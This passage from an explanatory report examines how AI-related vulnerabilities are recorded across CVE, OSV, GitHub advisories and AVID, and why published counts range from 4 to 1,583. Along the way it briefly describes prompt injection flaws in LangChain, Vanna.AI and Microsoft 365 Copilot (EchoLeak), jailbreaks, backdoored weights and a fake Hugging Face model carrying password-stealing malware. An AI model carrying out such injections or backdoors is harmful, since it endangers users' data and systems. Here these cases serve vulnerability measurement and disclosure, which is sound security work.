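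Two flaws are too few to estimate how common this is across TensorFlow. The security site Radical Notion gives totals for each package but doesn't explain them well. Its page *PyPI tensorflow Vulnerabilities* gives 234 CVE Records, and its pages for tensorflow-cpu and tensorflow-gpu give 287 each. The three counts add up to 808, but there could be as few as 287 different flaws if the lists overlap. Oddly, the main package has the fewest. Radical Notion also finds public exploits for 46 flaws in each of the other two packages and none for the main one, which suggests gaps in its data more than a safer product.

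TensorFlow's developers have since withdrawn tensorflow-gpu and tell users to install "tensorflow" instead, according to ecosyste.ms' *tensorflow-gpu*. Someone who gets an alert about the old package may therefore need to switch packages, and they can't learn this from a version number alone.

### Software that package names don't cover

TensorFlow's memory flaw is in the project's own compiled code, so its developers could report it against the Python package. A Python package can also include a copy of another project's C++ library. OSV may have a record for a flaw in that library, but a scanner that checks only Python package names won't find it unless someone also files a record for the Python package. OSV's format accepts one registry for C and C++ packages, ConanCenter, but in September 2026 OSV's *Vulnerability Database* showed no records under that name and 104,013 that relied on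 Git.

Distributors of container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, often repackage software under their own names and version numbers. OSV's *CGA-pw9p-fg5g-67ff* (2025) is a Chainguard record for "tensorflow-cpu-jupyter", with the fix in version 2.20.0-r4. Chainguard adds the "-r4" itself, so the record doesn't help someone who installed TensorFlow from PyPI. The record lists the original CVE ID as "related", although "upstream" would describe the connection better.

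CleanStart, another distributor, does use the upstream field. OSV's *CLEANSTART-2026-SI76903* (2026) covers two CVE IDs in one record because a single update to CleanStart's TensorFlow package fixed both. Counting records can therefore undercount flaws, and it can also overcount them because TensorFlow's PYSEC records split one flaw among several records.

Tools that people install from source code or with a downloaded installer may have no registry name. In *Ecosystem support for tooling that is outside of the language or os*, westonsteimel (2022) asked for a standard way to name such tools in OSV. A contributor to a related GitHub discussion complained that many real flaws remain unreviewed because their software fits none of OSV's ecosystems. OSV can still record these flaws by commit, but the user's scanner then needs the commit the tool came from.

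GitHub will assign CVE IDs to flaws in projects on its site even if the projects publish no package in a supported registry. In 2025, such projects accounted for most of the CVE IDs it published for the first time, with 1,480 against 1,423 for projects in supported registries. GitHub can therefore assign an ID to a flaw in an AI tool and write its CVE Record without sending a Dependabot alert.

GitHub and OSV don't require a CVE ID, which makes it easier to include flaws that lack one, but these flaws are harder to match across databases. For example, GitLab's *GMS-2022-6995* (2022) was a TensorFlow entry with only a GitLab identifier. GitLab's staff have since emptied it and marked it as a duplicate of a GitHub advisory. The page was last updated in January 2026, more than three years after its first date.

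### Models on Hugging Face

GitHub's documentation lists 12 supported ecosystems, and Hugging Face is not among them. pkg.go.dev's *osvconstants* (2026) reproduces the OSV project's list from April 2026, which has 48 ecosystems but no site for sharing models. OSV's website also had no category for such sites in September.

The OSV format could cover models without much difficulty. OSV already accepts records for extensions to the code editor Visual Studio Code, and its maintainers invite proposals for new ecosystems. A model on Hugging Face has an owner and a name, and its files are in a Git repository, so a record could identify bad weights by commit. But programs often load a model by name from inside their code and don't list it with their other dependencies. Dependabot would need to detect models loaded this way before such a record could produce an alert.

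An attack in May 2026 shows the difference the registry makes. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attacker copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word and added a Python script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The repository was among the most popular on Hugging Face and showed more than 200,000 downloads in a day, though the attacker probably inflated that number.

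If the attacker had put the same script in a PyPI package, anyone could have reported it to OpenSSF's *malicious packages* collection, which accepts OSV-format reports on packages from any ecosystem. The report would have received an identifier that scanners could look up. GitHub has also imported these reports since July, so Dependabot would warn projects that use the package and have malware alerts turned on.

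OpenSSF's rules exclude the Hugging Face repository because it isn't part of an accepted ecosystem. It is also unlikely to get a CVE ID, because the script is general-purpose malware. HiddenLayer could publish a warning and Hugging Face could take the files down, but neither step would automatically alert a company that had already downloaded them. Some security companies sell scanning that covers this gap. *Announcing Experimental Malware Scanning for the Hugging Face Ecosystem* (Jiang, 2025) describes one such service from Socket, but its customers have no shared identifier for comparing its findings with another company's.

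A backdoor in published weights is even harder to record than the fake Privacy Filter. GitHub defines a vulnerability as a problem "in a project's code", and the weights contain no obvious code for a curator to examine. The definition also excludes most jailbreaks. The memory bug in vLLM can qualify, and so can prompt injection if the faulty assistant is a package that people install. If a company runs the assistant only on its own servers, GitHub's curators have no package to name.

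## How the choice of scope changes the count

Flaws that fit no database are also missing from the statistics compiled from those databases. Even researchers who count only published flaws disagree about how many concern AI. Security companies' totals for 2024 range from 4 to 1,583 because the companies counted different products as AI and different problems as AI vulnerabilities.

### Maugeri's study of the CVE list

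*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) examined whether the CVE Program is ready for flaws in AI products. For the study, AI agents sorted about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 into three categories, using an "actor-critic" arrangement in which one agent proposes an answer and another criticizes it.

| Category | Share of CVEs | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Non-AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
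| AI supply chain (traditional flaws in the software behind AI systems) | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI (attacks aimed at the AI itself) | 0.52% | 670 |

By these definitions, the Ollama memory bug would be a supply chain flaw and EchoLeak would presumably be adversarial AI. But EchoLeak's CVE ID is assigned to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an application. The 670 adversarial records are therefore not a count of model flaws, and they don't show that CNAs often assign IDs to models. Maugeri sorted flaws by type of threat, while NVIDIA's argument is about which product should get the ID.

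The agents also matched the adversarial records to attack types in a 2025 NIST taxonomy. Disclosures with adversarial implications became more common from 2024 onward, but some of NIST's attack types had few records. Maugeri concludes that those types need more research and more detailed reporting. Some of the gaps may instead exist because a researcher who, for example, gets a model to repeat its training data may not find a CNA willing to assign an ID.

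Maugeri's summary of the study gives no error rate for the classifier, and even a low one could greatly distort the count for a category this rare. If the agents wrongly labelled 1 in 200 of the non-AI records as adversarial, they would add about 630 false entries, nearly as many as the whole category contains. AI would still account for a small share of CVEs after an error of that size, but the two-to-one ratio between supply chain and adversarial flaws might not hold.

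The agents also had to work from CVE Records, which are often short. GitLab's record for its prompt injection flaw, for example, doesn't identify the AI feature at fault. Maugeri recommends that future studies use more advanced language models and add outside material, such as the full text of advisories and related CWE entries.

### Wallarm's 439 and Fluency's four

Wallarm, which sells API security, counted 439 AI-related CVEs in 2024. Wallarm's *What CISOs and CIOs Need to Know* (2025) gives this as a 1,025% increase over 2023, which implies 39 CVEs that year. The 1,205% figure in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Surge Drives Record 1205% Increase in API Vulnerabilities* probably has two digits swapped, because no whole number of CVEs in 2023 would produce a 1,205% rise to 439.

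Wallarm counted what it calls "AI-related API vulnerabilities", a category that includes memory corruption and weak authentication. According to Cybersecurity News' *2025 API Threats Report*, the company collected CVEs and bug bounty disclosures centred on APIs, then sorted them by CWE type. The examples include flaws in PaddlePaddle, a machine learning framework, and MLflow, a tool for managing machine learning projects. Wallarm reported that 98.9% of the AI-related CVEs involved APIs, a result the method almost guaranteed if the search began with API flaws.

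Wallarm's *API ThreatStats Report 2026* (2026) describes the fixed rules that the company later used to classify exploited flaws. The rules combined keywords, product type, CWE types and signs in the CVSS data that an attacker could reach the flaw over a network. A flaw could meet these criteria even if no model had misbehaved. Under these rules, 58 (24%) of the 245 flaws that CISA added in 2025 to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities were AI-related.

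That share looks high. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* covers more than 1,250 CVEs that the security company tracks across 50 AI vendors, and reports evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them, or about 53. That evidence includes published demonstration code as well as real attacks. Wallarm found more AI flaws in one year of CISA's catalogue than Expel found with any such evidence. The two companies didn't look at the same products or dates, but Wallarm probably also used a much broader definition of an AI product.

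Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) criticizes Wallarm's first report for treating almost any flaw near an API as an AI vulnerability, and attributes this to the company's marketing priorities. Fluency, also a security vendor, searched NVD for flaws in "AI frameworks and their implementations", leaving out secondary tools. It found four for 2024, all prompt injections:

- In LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, a prompt could lead to SQL injection.
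- In Vanna.AI, which turns questions into database queries, a prompt could lead to code execution.
- PandasAI, a tool for analysing data, had a similar flaw.
- The fourth was in Cursor, an AI code editor.

All four products are software built around a model, so even this very narrow count isn't a count of flaws in models.

Fluency Security's definition seems to allow more than four. Expel lists a 2024 flaw in how Ollama handled model paths and another in Hugging Face's Transformers library that let attackers run code. Both products are AI frameworks in the ordinary sense. Fluency Security's 2025 list, which had 13 entries at publication, did include similar flaws, such as unsafe data loading in BentoML, a tool for running models. But the list omits the PyTorch loading flaw from April 2025 and includes a crash in ASUS AI Suite 3, a utility for adjusting settings on ASUS motherboards.

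Most of the gap between 439 and 4 comes from ordinary bugs in software that runs or manages models. Wallarm counted memory errors in frameworks, for example, while Fluency Security's list for 2024 included only cases where the text given to a model caused the harm. Wallarm's number is closer to what a company running AI software has to patch, though its focus on APIs makes the sample unrepresentative. Fluency's list is too incomplete to use as a total, but it gives a better idea of how many new kinds of attack there are.

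### Other ways to draw the line

*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro, gives the largest count for 2024, at 1,583 AI-related flaws. The researchers filtered 330,239 CVEs by keyword and had a language model check the results. They found 6,086 AI-related flaws from 2018 to 2025.

Of the 6,086 flaws, 3,127, just over half, concern graphics chips and other AI hardware, including NVIDIA's drivers. Both AI companies and people who play video games depend on those drivers. Leaving out every flaw tagged as hardware would reduce the total to 2,959. For the years Maugeri studied, Girnus and colleagues classed 3.3% of CVEs as AI-related, about twice Maugeri's share. Their inclusion of hardware may explain much of the difference.

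Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, took a simpler approach. Its *Patch, Track, Repeat* lists the 24 names and phrases it searched for, such as "Ollama", "TensorFlow" and "prompt injection". The search is easy to repeat, but the count depends heavily on the list. "Copilot" isn't on it, so EchoLeak would count only if its record contained one of the listed terms.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
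|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency Security | 4 | 13 (part of the year) | Not comparable |
| Cisco Talos | 168 | 330 | 96% |
| Wallarm | 439 | 2,185 | 398% |
| Girnus and colleagues | 1,583 | 2,130 | 35% |

The growth rates vary almost as much as the totals. Wallarm acknowledges that its definitions changed between the two years. In 2025 it started from 67,058 "security bulletins" of all kinds, and only 36% of the AI flaws it found involved APIs. Wallarm says the number involving both AI and APIs rose by 79%, which is probably a fairer comparison than 398%. Even the 79% figure is unreliable, because Wallarm's report gives the 2024 overlap as 77% of the 439 flaws in one place, 434 in a chart and all 439 elsewhere.

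Wallarm and Girnus's team reached similar totals for 2025, but they didn't find the same flaws. Wallarm counted 315 related to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data, while Girnus's team counted 95 in MCP servers. Wallarm also started with more bulletins than the roughly 48,000 CVEs the other two teams give for the year, so some of its bulletins may describe the same flaw or have no CVE ID.

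Product names can also make a count of flaws in tools look like a count of flaws in models. Expel tracks 50 CVEs under "Claude", the name of Anthropic's models, but all of the exposure it describes is in tools such as Claude Code.

### Ten invented flaws and four counting rules

To see the effect of the counting rule alone, suppose researchers find ten flaws in a year, four of them in models. The table shows how many records each flaw gets. "Package advisories" means records in the GitHub Advisory Database and the Python community's database.

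| Invented flaw | In a model? | CVE Records | Package advisories | AVID reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bug in a library published as three packages | No | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Memory bug in a model server | No | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Code execution on loading a model file | No | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Prompt injection in an assistant that users install | No | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Prompt injection in a hosted assistant | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
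| Malicious package posing as an AI tool | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Jailbreak, tested on three models | Yes | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gender bias, measured with two tests | Yes | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model that repeats private training data | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Backdoor in published weights | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first flaw gets four advisories, one from GitHub and three from the Python database, as happened with one TensorFlow flaw. The CNAs in this example follow NVIDIA's view that failures such as data leakage don't fit the CVE definition, and nobody requests an ID for the backdoor. AVID's volunteers import two of the CVEs and test some models, but they don't know the backdoor's trigger.

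| Counting rule | Total | Records about models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE only | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| CVE plus package advisories | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Package advisories, deduplicated | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| AVID reports | 8 | 6 | 75% |

None of the four rules gives the correct count of ten flaws, 40% of them in models. Adding package advisories to the CVE count more than triples it but adds only one new flaw, the malicious package. The other ten advisories describe flaws that already have CVE Records.

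Two of the rules give a total of five, but they count different sets of flaws. The CVE count includes the hosted assistant, which has no package, and the deduplicated count includes the malicious package, which has no CVE ID. A researcher who got the same total from both sources might take the match as confirmation, even though each source omits a flaw that the other includes.

The AVID share depends on how many tests people run. The eight reports describe five flaws, three of them in models, so merging reports about the same flaw would reduce the share from 75% to 60%. Testing the jailbreak on ten more models would raise the unmerged share to 89% even if nobody found a new flaw. Readers could learn very little about AI models from a count of AVID's vulnerability entries, because Krawczyk and colleagues found none numbered later than 2023, and that gap reflects AVID's own activity.

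One disputed decision can also change the result. If a CNA gave the backdoor an ID, the CVE count would rise to six, and the share of CVEs about models would rise from 0% to 17%. The actual CVE list is far too large for one record to matter that much, but a policy applied to hundreds of similar cases could.

### Searching NVD after April 2026

NIST's decision to enrich only some CVE Records affects flaw counts based on NVD searches, because many records no longer get the standard product name or weakness type that those searches depend on. Records of flaws in little-known machine learning libraries are among the most likely to lack this information.

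Suppose researchers find 200 flaws in small machine learning libraries in each of two years. In the first year, NVD staff attach standard product names to 180 of them. In the second year, they do so for only 60, and CNAs supply names for another 20. A search by product name would find 180 flaws and then 80, an apparent fall of 56% even though nothing about the libraries has changed. The search would also make well-known products seem to account for a larger share of the flaws.

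Searching the CVE Records directly avoids some of this, because a CNA has to name an affected product. But CNAs don't use standard names consistently, and MITRE's Proofpoint record has no product name in its structured fields. A researcher would also need to search the descriptions and remove the false matches by hand.

Weakness types are even less reliable. Without NVD's analysis, the type has to come from the CNA, which may not provide one. A search for CWE-1427 would miss EchoLeak, which now has the broader CWE-74, and would return the Johnson Controls installer flaw, which has nothing to do with AI. Types are also missing from data that predates NIST's change. Girnus and colleagues ranked cross-site scripting (getting a website to run an attacker's code in a visitor's browser) as the most common weakness in AI software, but only 664 of their 6,086 flaws (11%) had a weakness type in their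 data, and those may not be typical of the rest.

A count limited to "critical" AI flaws also depends on whose severity scores the researcher uses. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared 44,180 CVEs that both NVD and a CNA had scored. For 73% of the CNAs, the median record differed from NVD's on at least one of the eight metrics that determine a CVSS score.

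People often treat a missing NVD score as agreement with the CNA. When Zhang and colleagues counted missing scores this way, the disagreement rate fell from 73% to 48%, although no scores had changed. This false agreement could grow as NVD staff review fewer records. The researchers also found that a program trained to predict one source's scores could lose up to 40% of its accuracy on another's. A study of AI flaws that uses NVD's scores for 2024 and CNAs' scores for 2026 might therefore find a change in severity that comes only from the change of scorer. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the two sources have agreed more often since 2025.

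The rules may change again, so a search repeated next year could give a different count for the same period. In August 2026, NIST asked for ideas on modernizing NVD, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* proposes four structural changes in response.

### What a low count of model flaws can show

A low count of model flaws in the CVE list shows that CNAs rarely name a model as the affected product, and that a company relying on CVE-based scanners will get few warnings about models. It also gives some support to the AI working group's view that most issues arise in applications, though that view may influence which issues get IDs.

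A low CVE count for AI models isn't evidence that they are secure. Cisco Talos cautions that CVE data doesn't capture jailbreaks or the extraction of training data, and OpenAI's policy rules out CVE IDs for jailbreaks of its models. Many flaws may never reach a CNA. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that only 18% of 264 AI vendors explicitly mention AI-related risks in their disclosure policies. A researcher who finds a poisoned model might reasonably assume that the other vendors don't want such reports.

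Counts also depend on who looks for flaws and where they look. Girnus and colleagues suspect that Western databases underrepresent Chinese AI products, because Tencent accounted for 8 of the 35 AI flaws submitted to Trend Micro's bug bounty programme. In their yearly totals, AI-related CVEs rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, mainly because Google audited TensorFlow, not because the software had become almost three times as dangerous. Likewise, a low count for a model nobody has audited is little evidence that it is safe.

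Small samples also make the share hard to estimate. None of the 21 CVE Records on weaknesses and attacks discussed earlier listed weights as the affected product. Even if those 21 had been a random sample of AI-related records, the true share that list weights could be as high as about 13%, at the 95% confidence level. They weren't a random sample, so the true share could be higher.

A low count can't settle whether models should get CVE IDs, because it could mean that model flaws are rare, as NVIDIA's supporters could argue, or that the rules exclude them, as their opponents could. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to examine the reports that CNAs rejected, most of which are private.

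### What to report with any count

A researcher who publishes a number of AI vulnerabilities should give enough detail for someone else to reproduce it and to see what it leaves out:

- **The source and the unit.** State which databases the count uses, the date of the search, and whether each item is a flaw, a CVE Record, an advisory or a test result.
- **What qualifies as AI.** Publish the list of products or keywords, and say whether it includes graphics drivers and general software with an AI feature.
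- **What qualifies as a vulnerability.** Say how the count treats malware, jailbreaks, bias and prompt injections that do no clear harm.
- **How duplicates were merged.** OSV's aliases link most records of the same flaw, but separate packages may need checking by hand.
- **Which date decides the year.** GitLab reserved CVE-2024-3303 in one year and published it in the next, so it could belong to either.
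- **Where the fault lies.** Give separate totals for models, applications and supporting software, with another for cases that are hard to place.
- **Missing data.** Give the number of records with no weakness type, product name or severity score, and say who supplied the values for the rest.
- **The error rate.** People should check a sample of the records the search rejected as well as those it accepted.

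Checking the rejected records requires a large sample. If a person checks 500 of the 126,000 CVEs that Maugeri's agents labelled non-AI and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 0.6%, or roughly 750 missed flaws, which is more than the entire adversarial category. Checking 5,000 and finding none would reduce the possible number to about 75, but it would take ten times as long.

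The CVE IDs are the most useful thing to publish, because readers can't check a bare total such as 439. Fluency Security's count is too narrow, but it comes with a list of IDs, so readers can see that it includes the motherboard utility and omits the PyTorch flaw.
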